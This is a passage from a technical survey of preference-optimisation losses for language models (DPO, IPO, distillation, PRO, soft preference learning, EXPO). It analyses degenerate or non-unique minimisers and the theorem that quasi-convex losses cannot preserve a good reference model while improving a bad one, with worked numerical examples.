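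The repaired method narrows the gap between the policy's preferences and the reward model's. It applies the entropy bonus only to text that is sufficiently probable under the reference model and keeps the KL penalty for the rest. Xiao and colleagues tested it on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, measuring the divergence between the two sets of preferences on pairs of the policy's own responses. For Llama-2-7B at $\lambda = 1$, the divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57. For OPT-1.3B, the best result was 0.68, compared with 1.16 for ordinary RLHF.

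These are real reductions, but neither model came close to a match. In the Llama run, perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64 and the average response grew from 108 to 254 tokens. Entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, which is odd for a method meant to preserve variety. The comparison also measures the policy against the reward model, so it does not show that the policy came closer to what people prefer.

Matching is also hard to achieve with Nash learning from human feedback, which trains towards the equilibrium of a game between two policies, each trying to produce the response that people prefer. Shi and colleagues show that if one response beats all the others (the Condorcet winner), the equilibrium policy always produces it. The equilibrium is a mixture of responses only if there is no such winner, as when preferences form a cycle. They also prove that, in general, no payoff that is a smooth function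 of the pairwise preferences can make $\pi^*$ the unique equilibrium. A payoff that also depends on the number of possible responses can have $\pi^*$ as an equilibrium, but for a language model that number is extremely large and in practice unknown.

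## Losses whose minimum is degenerate or not unique

DPO's interpolation between the reference and the most preferred response fails when each pair has only one label, as in most ordinary datasets, because every observed preference is then unanimous. A few extra labels per pair do not solve the problem. Azar and colleagues consider a response that 80% of people prefer to another. There is a 51% chance that three randomly drawn annotators would all choose it, making the observed preference unanimous again.

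### DPO with one label per pair

When a pair has one label, its DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(\lambda h)$, where the gap $h$ is the winner's log-ratio minus the loser's. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is 0.69 at a gap of 0, 0.47 at a gap of 5 and 0.007 at a gap of 50. It keeps falling towards zero without reaching it as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimises it. The winner's probability cannot exceed one, so the gap can grow without limit only if the loser's probability tends to zero.

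Strictly speaking, the loss then has no minimiser, only limits that training can approach. Neither $\lambda$ nor the reference affects those limits. Changing $\lambda$ only changes the gap needed to reach a given loss. At $\lambda = 1$, for example, a gap of 5 gives a loss of 0.007. The reference contributes a finite amount to the gap, which makes no difference as the gap goes to infinity.

Hu and colleagues show that changing the divergence does not prevent a degenerate minimum. The conditions for a valid $f$-DPO loss imply that $f'(u)$ tends to minus infinity as $u$ tends to zero. The loss therefore tends to zero as the loser's probability does, for any reference and any positive probability of the winner.

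Azar and colleagues confirmed the DPO result in an experiment with three responses and three labels: A beat B, B beat C, and A beat C. They trained for 18,000 steps and repeated each run ten times. DPO put all its probability on A at every $\lambda$ they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference when $\lambda$ was large.

### Where IPO stops

IPO's target for a single pair is a finite gap, $h = 1/(2\lambda)$, so $\lambda$ still controls the policy's distance from the reference. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the gap is 5, and since $e^5 \approx 148$, the policy's odds of the winner over the loser are 148 times the reference's. If these are the only two responses and the reference gives them equal probability, the policy gives the winner a probability of 99.3%. At $\lambda = 1$ the odds are only 1.65 times the reference's, and the winner's probability is 62%.

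A finite minimum can still be far from the right one. Suppose 60% of people prefer one response to another. If IPO were trained on the whole population's votes with $\lambda = 0.1$, its optimal gap would be $(0.6 - 0.5)/0.1 = 1$, a ratio of 2.7. With only one label, the ratio is 148, and there is a 40% chance that it favours the less popular response.

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) points out that IPO can also weaken a preference when given more evidence for it. Suppose A beat B, B beat C, and the reference is indifferent between all three. At $\lambda = 0.1$, IPO sets the log-probability gap for each pair to 5, which puts A ahead of C by 10 and makes A about 22,000 times as likely as C. If we add a label that A beat C, the target for that gap is also 5, and the best compromise reduces it from 10 to 6.7. A is then only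 about 790 times as likely as C.

Of the other losses in the family, the exponential loss also has no minimum at any finite gap, while the hinge loss is minimised by every gap of $1/\lambda$ or more.

### The condition for a finite DPO solution

DPO has a finite solution for some finite datasets. The condition comes from L. R. Ford's 1957 result on the Bradley–Terry model, which *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) restates for DPO. It uses a graph with a point for each response to a prompt, and an arrow from one response to another if at least one annotator preferred the first to the second. If the graph is strongly connected, meaning that one can get from any response to any other by following arrows, DPO has exactly one minimiser that gives every response a positive probability.

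To see why the condition is needed, suppose the responses split into two groups, with no arrow from the second group to the first. Multiplying the probability of every response in the first group by the same factor greater than 1, then rescaling, does not change how well the policy fits comparisons within each group. If any arrows lead from the first group to the second, the policy fits those comparisons better, and a larger factor would improve the fit again, so there is no finite solution. If no arrows connect the groups, the loss does not change, so many policies fit equally well.

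The three labels in Azar and colleagues' experiment give the arrows A→B, B→C and A→C. No arrow leads back to A, so A receives all the probability. If one more annotator prefers C to A, this adds the arrow C→A, and every response can then be reached from every other. With a uniform reference and $\lambda = 1$, the DPO minimiser becomes about $(0.48, 0.31, 0.21)$, so one extra label reduces A's probability from 1 to about 0.48.

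A prompt with two responses and one label always fails the condition, because it has a single arrow and no path back. Every dialogue in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data has this form. Datasets in which many people judge the same responses meet the condition much more often. Holliday and colleagues found that 1,320 of the 1,399 sets of judgments in CoVal, an OpenAI dataset, meet it.

The loss can also fail for only some responses. If A and B each win some comparisons against each other and both always beat C, then C's probability tends to zero while the ratio of A's probability to B's stays finite. Azar and colleagues expect this to be common, because a response that appears in the data only once or twice may never win. They argue that the policy should stay near the reference on such a response, since little is known about it.

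### Probability can move to responses nobody compared

A response that annotators never saw has no comparisons linking it to the others, so even perfect knowledge of the preferences among those others does not determine its probability.

Suppose that in the earlier example, with $\pi_{\text{ref}} = (0.4, 0.4, 0.2)$, the whole population compares A with B but nobody sees C. People prefer A by 2 to 1, so at $\lambda = 1$ the DPO loss is lowest whenever A is twice as probable as B. The BT-optimal policy $(0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$ and the policy $(0.002, 0.001, 0.997)$ therefore both minimise the loss, even though the second gives C 99.7% of the time and the data contain no information about C.

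Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, give the general construction. They take any DPO solution, multiply the probability of every sampled response by a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and distribute the remaining probability among the unsampled responses in any way. This leaves all the ratios in the loss unchanged, so the new policy is also a solution, however small $\alpha$ is.

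IPO shares this fault, because the fault doesn't depend on infinite rewards. Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a unique minimum if the policy is restricted to responses that the sampling process can produce. They also show that the proof fails without this restriction, using an example in which the data contain only two of three possible responses. Real datasets also leave out responses, since they cover only a tiny fraction of all possible texts.

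RLHF avoids the problem because its KL penalty applies to the policy's own responses, including those absent from the preference data. DPO is equivalent to RLHF at the right solution, but on a finite set of pairs many other solutions have the same DPO loss.

### Fisch and colleagues' theorem and the bag-of-words case

Fisch and colleagues show that DPO's global optima are both degenerate and non-unique when no response appears in more than one pair and the policy has a separate parameter for each response. The optima are then exactly the limits in which the losers' total probability tends to zero and every winner keeps some positive probability, however small. If the reference gives both responses equal probability, a policy that gives the winner $10^{-9}$ and the loser $10^{-30}$ has a log-probability gap of 48. At $\lambda = 0.1$ its loss is 0.008, although it would practically never produce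 either response.

Separate parameters are unrealistic, since every update to a neural network affects many responses. Fisch and colleagues therefore also study a bag-of-words policy, a model with shared parameters that draws each token independently from one fixed distribution. Tokens that occur equally often in both responses cancel in the gradient of the DPO loss, so training raises the probability of tokens that are more frequent in the winner and lowers the probability of those that are more frequent in the loser.

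Suppose the vocabulary is "the", "cat", "dog" and "sat", all equally likely at first. The winner is "the cat sat" and the loser is "the dog sat". DPO raises "cat" and lowers "dog" by the same amount, with these results:

| Gap $h$ | "the cat sat" | "the dog sat" | "cat cat cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 1.4 | 2.2% | 0.5% | 8.8% |
| 6 | 0.2% | 0.0005% | 75% |

The winner's probability rises a little and then collapses, while the loss keeps falling. Fisch and colleagues prove that an upper bound on the winner's probability falls with each step, and that probability moves to strings made only of the tokens that most distinguish the winner from the loser. Real language models take word order into account, so training would be unlikely to make them repeat "cat". The example still shows that sharing parameters is not enough to keep probability on the winner, and winners'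 probabilities often fall in real training too.

### Distilling a reward model

Azar and colleagues suggest that unanimous labels are less of a problem for RLHF because its reward model never fits them perfectly. Developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite. DPO skips the reward model, so it lacks this protection.

Fisch and colleagues' remedy is to bring it back. They first train a reward model $r$ on the labels, then train the policy to reproduce its score differences by minimising

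$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \lambda h_\theta\big)^2\Big],$$

where $h_\theta$ now runs from $y_1$ to $y_2$. The best gap is the difference in scores divided by $\lambda$, which is finite whenever the scores are. If the training pairs cover all pairs of possible responses, the minimiser is exactly the RLHF solution for that reward, whether or not the Bradley–Terry model holds.

Distillation depends on the reward model's training having stopped at sensible scores. A flexible reward model trained indefinitely on unanimous labels would produce unbounded scores, so distillation moves part of the problem to reward-model training, where developers have more ways to control it. The condition about covering all pairs also matters, because on a limited set of pairs the distillation loss constrains unseen responses no more than DPO does. However, distillation needs no human labels for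 its pairs, so developers can add as many as they can generate and score.

A second remedy adds the penalty $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which is infinite if the policy gives zero probability to any response the reference can produce. Fisch and colleagues prove that an approximate version gives DPO a finite optimum on a single pair. The exact penalty also determines the probabilities of unseen responses, because it depends on the policy's probability for every response the reference can produce.

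They tested these methods on summarisation, using a small version of Google's PaLM 2. One reward model provided all the labels and scored the results. The longer summary won in 20% to 80% of pairs, depending on the training set. When it won half the time or less, all three variants with distillation beat DPO and IPO, and the best used five reward models with different length biases. The penalty without distillation did no better than the distillation methods. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, with no added bias, plain distillation and DPO each won 48.2% of comparisons. These results support using distillation to protect against biased data, but they are weak evidence that DPO's degenerate optima were causing harm, because the experiment did not vary how close training came to those optima.

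### Proximalized Preference Optimization

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, trace the indeterminacy to a regulariser hidden inside the DPO loss. For a pair in which the first response wins a share $p$ of the time, the identity $\log\sigma(t) - \log\sigma(-t) = t$ lets one rewrite the expected loss as

$$-\big(p - \tfrac12\big)\lambda h \;+\; D(\lambda h) \;+\; \log 2, \qquad D(t) = -\tfrac12\log\big[4\,\sigma(t)\,\sigma(-t)\big].$$

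The first term favours a higher implicit reward for the more popular response. The second is the KL divergence from a fair coin to a coin that lands heads with probability $\sigma(t)$. It is zero when the two implicit rewards are equal, grows as they separate, and does not depend on the labels.

This form also shows why DPO has no minimum with one label. At $p = 1$ the first term has slope $-\tfrac12$ in $\lambda h$, while the regulariser's slope approaches $\tfrac12$ but never reaches it, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. If the regulariser had twice the weight, the minimum would be at $\lambda h = \log 3$.

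Averaged over all pairs, the first term gives each response a score of its own: its chance of beating a randomly drawn response, minus one half. Labels are necessary for this part. The regulariser needs none, yet standard DPO computes it only on labelled pairs, where it cannot detect the winner and the loser both losing probability to unseen text. Guo and colleagues therefore apply it to all responses, using a distribution $\mu$ that gives each one positive weight, and multiply it by a new coefficient $\alpha$. Any optimum $\hat\pi$ must then satisfy, for every response $y$,

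$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \mu}\!\left[\sigma\!\left(\lambda\log\frac{\hat\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \lambda\log\frac{\hat\pi(y')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}\right) - \tfrac12\right] = \frac{\hat\mu(y)}{\mu(y)}\,\hat s(y).$$

Here $\hat\mu(y)$ is the response's share of the data and $\hat s(y)$ is its observed score. For an unseen response the right side is zero. The left side increases with $\hat\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, so all unseen responses must have the same ratio $C$, and the policy can no longer move probability to an arbitrary one of them. Responses with positive scores have ratios above $C$, and those with negative scores have ratios below it. With one pair per prompt, the winner must end above its reference probability, because the ratios average to one under the reference and the winner's ratio is the largest.

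An optimum exists only if $\alpha$ is large enough, since the left side cannot exceed $\alpha/2$. The other obstacle is the sum over all possible texts. The practical method, PRO, treats all unseen responses as a single "hyper response", whose probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled responses. This adds almost no computation.

One version of PRO amounts to DPO with artificial ties between the hyper response and every labelled response. In Ford's graph, each tie adds arrows in both directions between the two responses. This creates a path from the loser to the winner through the hyper response, so the graph is strongly connected and the solution is finite and unique.

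With the practical version of its regulariser, PRO's minimum is unique only for the probabilities of the labelled responses and the total probability of the rest. PRO therefore does not control how probability moves among the unlabelled responses. Guo and colleagues consider this a minor problem because almost all of those responses start with extremely low probabilities. But any particular long response is improbable, including the labelled ones, so the hyper response, which groups all the unlabelled responses, contains nearly everything the model would generate. The full regulariser removes this indeterminacy.

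When Guo and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B on Anthropic's data at $\lambda = 0.1$, DPO's responses became much longer and its win rate fell during training. Both stayed steady under PRO. Guo and colleagues take growing length as a sign that the policy is exploiting the loss, but this evidence is indirect. Response length also doubled under KTO, which scores good and bad responses separately and so should not have this indeterminacy.

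### Stopping before the minimum

The theorems identify policies that the loss does not rule out, but they do not imply that every DPO model will collapse, because developers do not train DPO to its minimum. They often make only one pass over the data, and training from the reference may never come near those policies. Hu and colleagues accept that trained DPO models still reflect the reference, which they attribute to hidden constraints such as early stopping and weight decay.

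The reply implies that $\lambda$ does not do what its name suggests. According to Fisch and colleagues, $\lambda$ can slow convergence to a degenerate solution but cannot change where training converges. If the final policy is reasonable, that is because of the learning rate, the number of steps and the network, none of which appear in the derivation of DPO from RLHF.

Under early stopping, weaker regularisation (a smaller $\lambda$) can leave the policy closer to the reference. An example is one pair with one label, where plain gradient descent adjusts the gap directly in small steps. When the learning rate times the number of steps reaches 10, the gap is 2.2 at $\lambda = 1$ but only 0.5 at $\lambda = 0.1$, because $\lambda$ also multiplies the gradient. When that product reaches 1,000, the order has reversed, with gaps of 6.9 and 22 respectively. Adam's rescaling of gradients would reduce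 the early difference, so the effect of $\lambda$ depends on the optimiser as well as the stopping time.

Early stopping also applies the same stopping time to every pair in the dataset. In the bag-of-words model, the winner's probability collapses fastest when the two responses are nearly the same. Fisch and colleagues conclude that stopping early enough to prevent this collapse leaves the policy undertrained on pairs that differ more.

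## Keeping good behaviour while improving bad behaviour

The regularisation strength $\lambda$, like the stopping time, is normally one number for a whole dataset, although a reference model does better on some prompts than on others. In 2024 Hu and colleagues asked whether a loss can allow for this difference. They divided prompts into good ones, where the reference model already equals the BT-optimal policy $\pi^*$, and bad ones, where it is some distance from $\pi^*$. Preservation requires the minimiser to stay at $\pi^*$ on the good prompts while moving closer to $\pi^*$ on the bad ones. They proved that no loss in the quasi-convex family can do both.

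### The theorem and its proof

The formal version, as Hu and colleagues stated it in 2025, makes four assumptions about the data:

1. The good prompts and the bad prompts form two disjoint sets, which together cover the data.
2. Annotators compare only one pair of responses for each prompt.
3. The Bradley–Terry model holds, and every preference probability lies strictly between 0 and 1.
4. At least one good prompt and one bad prompt have the same preference probability.

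Under these assumptions, if the minimiser is closer than the reference to $\pi^*$ on the bad prompts, it must differ from $\pi^*$ somewhere on the good prompts. This holds for every loss in the family and every $\lambda$.

The proof looks at one prompt at a time. Let $p$ be the share of people who prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, and let $u = \mu[\rho_\theta(y_1)] - \mu[\rho_\theta(y_2)]$ be the policy's shift away from the reference on that pair. The prompt's expected loss is

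$$p\,\psi(u, \lambda) + (1-p)\,\psi(-u, \lambda).$$

As in the argument about strong interpolation, the best shift depends only on $p$ and $\lambda$, not on the reference. Now take a good prompt and a bad prompt with the same $p$. To improve the policy on the bad prompt, the best shift must be nonzero. The same shift is then best for the good prompt, where any nonzero shift moves the policy away from $\pi^*$.

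### Two responses and a 70% majority

Suppose a prompt has two responses and 70% of people prefer the first, so $\pi^*$ gives it a probability of 0.70. A good reference also gives it 0.70, and a bad one gives it 0.30. At $\lambda = 1$, DPO multiplies the reference's odds by the population's preference odds of 7:3. The good reference's odds go from 7:3 to 49:9, a probability of about 0.84, and the bad reference's go from 3:7 to 1:1, a probability of 0.50. IPO adds $0.7 - 0.5 = 0.2$ to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by only 1.22.

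| Loss | $\lambda$ | Good prompt, from 0.70 | Bad prompt, from 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| DPO | 1 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| DPO | 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| IPO | 1 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| IPO | 0.24 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| $f$-DPO, forward KL | 1 | 0.82 | 0.51 |

At $\lambda = 1$, IPO changes the good prompt less than DPO does, but it also improves the bad prompt less. At $\lambda = 0.24$, it gives the same results on both prompts as DPO at $\lambda = 1$. Whenever $\mu$ is the logarithm, the log-odds change by the same amount on both prompts, so the outcome on the bad prompt determines the outcome on the good one. Replacing DPO with IPO or another GPO loss therefore cannot improve the trade-off in this example. Using the forward KL divergence improves it slightly.

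Whether the trade is worth making depends on the mix of prompts and on how much people disagree. With equal numbers of good and bad prompts, DPO at $\lambda = 1$ reduces the average distance from 0.70 (0.20 before, 0.17 after). With nine good prompts for each bad one, it increases that distance (0.04 before, 0.15 after). On good prompts at $\lambda = 1$, DPO overshoots most, by about 0.15, when roughly three quarters of people agree, and by only 0.01 when 99% agree.

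A general bound limits the damage. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), which is concerned with keeping a model's stored knowledge intact, compares the RLHF objective at its optimum with its value at the reference and obtains

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{\Delta r}{\lambda},$$

where $\Delta r$ is the gain in expected reward. Pinsker's inequality converts this into a limit on the change in any probability. For the good prompt at $\lambda = 1$, the limit is 0.25 and the actual change is 0.14. At $\lambda = 0.1$, a common setting, the limit is above 1 and so rules nothing out.

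### The two-prompt experiment

Hu and colleagues tested preservation in a computer experiment with one good prompt and one bad prompt, drawn equally often. Each prompt had three possible responses, and the policy had a separate parameter for each of the six prompt-response pairs. The table gives their probabilities for responses A, B and C, followed by the exact DPO minimisers calculated from the formula.

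| | Good prompt | Bad prompt |
|---|---|---|
| $\pi^*$ | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.40, 0.20, 0.40 |
| Reference | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 |
| DPO, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.78, 0.20, 0.02 | 0.67, 0.11, 0.22 |
| DPO, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.75, 0.00, 0.25 |

On the good prompt, DPO, IPO and $f$-DPO all moved further from $\pi^*$ as $\lambda$ fell. Only EXPO stayed at $\pi^*$ on the good prompt while improving on the reference policy for the bad prompt.

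The bad prompt is an odd choice for testing this theorem. People like A and C equally, but the reference gives A three times the probability of C. An even split in preferences shifts no probability between the two, so all three older losses keep the ratio at 3 to 1 for every $\lambda$. They only move probability away from B, which the reference had exactly right. The total variation distance from the correct distribution, which is the largest difference in the probability of any set of responses, rises from 0.20 at the reference to 0.27 at $\lambda = 1$ and approaches 0.35 as $\lambda$ tends to zero.

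The older losses thus fail on both prompts, whereas the theorem concerns losses that improve behaviour on one at the expense of the other. The experiment confirms that the older losses disturb a good reference, but it doesn't show how much improvement a developer would get in exchange, because these losses bring no improvement on this bad prompt.

### Giving the policy and the reference separate weights

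A small change to DPO is enough to escape the theorem. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, proposed soft preference learning, whose loss gives the policy a weight of $\alpha$ and the reference a weight of $\lambda$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log \sigma\!\left(\alpha \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

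Setting $\alpha = \lambda$ gives DPO. With any other $\alpha$, the loss no longer depends only on the policy's movement from the reference, so it lies outside the quasi-convex family. For two responses, its minimiser has odds of

$$\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} = \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\right)^{\lambda/\alpha} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

On a good prompt the two odds on the right are equal, so the policy doesn't change if their exponents sum to one, which happens when $\alpha = 1 + \lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\alpha = 2$, the good prompt stays at 0.70 and the bad one rises from 0.30 to 0.50. DPO with $\lambda = 1$ improves the bad prompt by the same amount but overshoots on the good one.

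Slocum and colleagues were aiming for more varied output, not for this criterion. In their experiments the method worked best with $\alpha$ between $\lambda$ and 1, which is below the value that preserves a good reference. Quality fell when $\alpha$ was large, and they suggest noisy labels may be one reason. If the 30% in the example are mostly careless annotators, a probability of 0.84 is better than 0.70, because a policy that exaggerates the majority corrects their mistakes, as a majority vote would.

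### Whether overshooting $\pi^*$ is a fault

RLHF with a perfect reward model has the same optimum as DPO, so it fails the criterion too. Xiao and colleagues count this kind of result against RLHF. Someone who accepts the RLHF objective as the right goal could just as well count the result against the criterion.

The overshoot is an improvement when judged by win rate, because the policy at 0.84 beats the good reference in 53% of comparisons. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that a measure respects the preference data only if it scores a response higher when people are more likely to prefer it, and weights prompts and responses by how often they occur. They prove that only win rate, and versions of it that first rescale the preference probabilities, meet both conditions. On this view, the reference was not optimal at 0.70, so it did not need to be preserved.

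The same holds for expected reward. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that the RLHF optimum has a higher expected true reward than the reference, provided that the reward model ranks the responses correctly, the reference gives each response some probability, and the true rewards are not all equal. The gain is proportional to the covariance, under the reference, between the true reward and $e^{r/\lambda}$, which is positive because the two rise together. So with accurate preferences, the exact optimum does not lower the expected true reward on any prompt, whether the reference did well or badly on it.

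Hu and colleagues' 2024 definition of a BT-optimal policy was also looser. It required only that the policy rank responses in the order people prefer them, which a policy at 0.84 does as well as one at 0.70. The 2025 definition requires the exact proportions, and DPO's failure depends on that requirement. The failure is therefore serious mainly for prompts about opinion or taste, and it is weak evidence about whether DPO makes a model forget correct answers.

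*InSPO* (2025) goes beyond preserving good behaviour and argues that the optimal policy should not depend on the reference at all. If that policy were $\pi^*$, the trained policy would match $\pi^*$ on both good and bad prompts. But a loss with this property would violate both interpolation criteria, which require the policy to return to the reference at high $\lambda$.

### The reference as prior evidence

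The overshoot looks natural on a Bayesian reading. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes the RLHF optimum as a posterior distribution, with the reference as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. Holliday and colleagues give a formal version for DPO. If two independent sources each favour the first response by 7 to 3, together they favour it by 49 to 9, so the expected posterior is about 0.84.

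The two sources may not be independent. Rafailov and colleagues sometimes train the reference on the winning responses. With one pair per prompt and enough votes, a model that fits those winners perfectly gives the first response a probability of 0.70, because that response won 70% of the votes. This reference already equals $\pi^*$, so running DPO on the same votes counts them twice.

The size of the update is also hard to defend as Bayesian. DPO has the same minimiser whether the first response wins 7 of 10 votes or 700 of 1,000, although the second result is much stronger evidence that most people prefer that response. The Bayesian reading works best when the reference model's preferences come from other data and $\lambda$ reflects how much the new votes should count.

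### Relaxing the assumptions

The result does not require the reference to equal $\pi^*$ exactly, which no real reference does. In the two-response example at $\lambda = 1$, DPO moves every reference above about 0.61, including a nearly correct one at 0.65, further from 0.70. It moves every reference below that threshold closer.

For most losses, the assumptions of one pair per prompt and of equal preference probabilities are unnecessary. Start at the reference on a prompt with any number of responses. Raise the probability of the most popular one slightly and shrink the others in proportion. Pairs without that response are unaffected, since their two ratios remain equal. In a pair that includes it, the difference in scores rises from zero to some small $t$, and the expected loss changes by about

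$$(2p - 1)\,\psi'(0)\,t,$$

where $p$ is the share who prefer the popular response and $\psi'(0)$ is the slope of the loss at zero. Since $p$ is at least one half, the loss falls whenever the slope is negative and people are not evenly split over every pair. DPO, IPO, $f$-DPO and all GPO losses have a negative slope there. None of them can leave a reference alone on a prompt where people have a preference, whatever happens on other prompts. The assumption of equal probabilities matters only for unusual losses that are flat at zero, some of which could ignore small majorities and respond to large ones.

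The effect of dropping the third assumption depends on why a preference probability is 0 or 1. If the whole population agrees, $\pi^*$ always gives the popular response and DPO moves towards it, so there is no conflict. If the observed preference is unanimous only because the pair has one label, the failure gets worse. On the good prompt, which starts at 0.70, IPO with $\lambda = 1$ moves to 0.79 if the label favours the popular response and to 0.59 if it does not, while DPO tends to 1 or 0 respectively.

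The theorem also assumes that $\lambda$ is the same for every prompt. A developer who knew which prompts were good could give them a higher $\lambda$ to protect them. But identifying these prompts would require estimating $\pi^*$ for each prompt, which is not possible with a dataset that has one label per pair.

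## EXPO: losses designed to meet the interpolation and preservation criteria

Both impossibility results hold because a loss in the quasi-convex family measures only how far the policy has moved from the reference. To avoid them, Hu and colleagues wrote a loss that compares the policy itself with people's preferences and brings in the reference separately. They called it TYPO ("tame your preference optimization") in 2024. In 2025 they renamed the approach explicit preference optimisation (EXPO) and added a second loss.

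Both losses use the policy's implied preference, which for a given prompt is

$$p_\theta(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_1)}{\pi_\theta(y_1) + \pi_\theta(y_2)}.$$

This is the probability that the policy's response is $y_1$, given that it is one of the two. The BT-optimal policy $\pi^*$ is defined as the policy whose implied preferences equal the population's. The reference policy also has implied preferences, $p_{\text{ref}}$, so the preferences of the policy, the population and the reference are all probabilities for the same pair.

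### The compositional loss

The first EXPO loss adds two terms:

$$\ell_{\text{comp}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\left[\log\left(1 + \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}\right)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The preference term is the negative logarithm of the policy's implied preference for the winner. Its average over the labels equals the KL divergence from the population's preference to the policy's, plus a constant, so the average is lowest when the two preferences match.

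The other term equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$ plus a constant. RLHF instead penalises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, which requires samples from the policy as it changes. This term uses samples from the reference, so developers can generate them before training. The samples need no labels, so they can include prompts for which nobody has compared responses.

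For a prompt with only two possible responses, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$p_\theta = \frac{p^* + \lambda\, p_{\text{ref}}}{1 + \lambda},$$

a weighted average of the population's preference and the reference's.

### The regression loss

The second loss aims at such an average directly. With $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, it is

$$\ell_{\text{reg}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(p_\theta - [\lambda\, p_{\text{ref}} + (1-\lambda)\, p^*]\big)^2\Big].$$

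Nobody knows $p^*$, but Hu and colleagues prove that one can put the observed label in its place. Take a fixed pair and let each symbol refer to the preference for $y_1$ over $y_2$. If $y_1$ wins, the target becomes $\lambda p_{\text{ref}} + (1-\lambda)$. If $y_2$ wins, it becomes $\lambda p_{\text{ref}}$. These happen with probabilities $p^*$ and $1 - p^*$, so the expected loss is

$$p^*\big(p_\theta - \lambda p_{\text{ref}} - (1-\lambda)\big)^2 + (1-p^*)\big(p_\theta - \lambda p_{\text{ref}}\big)^2 = \big(p_\theta - [\lambda p_{\text{ref}} + (1-\lambda)p^*]\big)^2 + (1-\lambda)^2 p^*(1-p^*).$$

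The last term does not depend on the policy. Using labels therefore makes each gradient noisier but leaves the minimum where it was.

The replacement works because the target is linear in $p^*$. Hu and colleagues also considered averaging log-odds, which would look more like IPO, but found that the equivalence no longer holds. For example, a single label gives a probability of 1, which has infinite log-odds.

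### One pair with one label

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, the reference gives them equal probability, and one annotator has chosen between them. At $\lambda = 0.2$ the regression loss gives the winner a probability of $0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 = 0.90$. At $\lambda = 0.05$ the compositional loss gives it $1.025/1.05 \approx 0.976$. Hu and colleagues used these values of $\lambda$ on Anthropic's data. On the same pair, DPO has no finite solution at any $\lambda$, and IPO at $\lambda = 0.1$ gives the winner a probability of 0.993.

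The two EXPO losses use different scales for $\lambda$. With two responses, the compositional loss at strength $\lambda$ has the same minimum as the regression loss at $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, so a compositional run would need $\lambda = 0.25$ to match a regression run at 0.2.

### Why both losses meet the criteria

As $\lambda$ tends to zero, only the comparison with the population's preferences remains in either loss. If annotators have compared every pair, $\pi^*$ is the only policy that matches all of those preferences. The compositional loss leads back to the reference as $\lambda$ grows without limit, because the KL term dominates. The regression loss does so at $\lambda = 1$, where its target is $p_{\text{ref}}$ alone. Both losses therefore satisfy strong interpolation.

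The table gives minimisers for the three-response example, where $\pi^* = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$, $\pi_{\text{ref}} = (0.4, 0.4, 0.2)$, and the three pairs are equally common.

| Compositional $\lambda$ | A, B, C | Regression $\lambda$ | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.41, 0.40, 0.19 | 0.8 | 0.44, 0.38, 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.47, 0.38, 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.49, 0.36, 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.57, 0.32, 0.11 | 0.2 | 0.56, 0.32, 0.12 |
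| 0.01 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |

DPO at $\lambda = 0.1$ gave A a probability of 0.999 on the same data.

With three or more responses, the regression loss usually cannot meet all its targets at intermediate values of $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the target odds are 1.4 for A over B, 2.43 for B over C and 3.2 for A over C. No policy can match all three, because its odds for A over C must equal the product of the other two, which is 3.4. The minimiser is therefore a compromise that depends on how often each pair appears.

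Both losses also meet the preservation criterion. On a good prompt, the reference policy equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ minimises both terms of the compositional loss, and therefore their sum, at every $\lambda$. In the regression loss, $p_{\text{ref}}$ equals $p^*$, so their average is also $p^*$. Neither argument assumes anything about other prompts.

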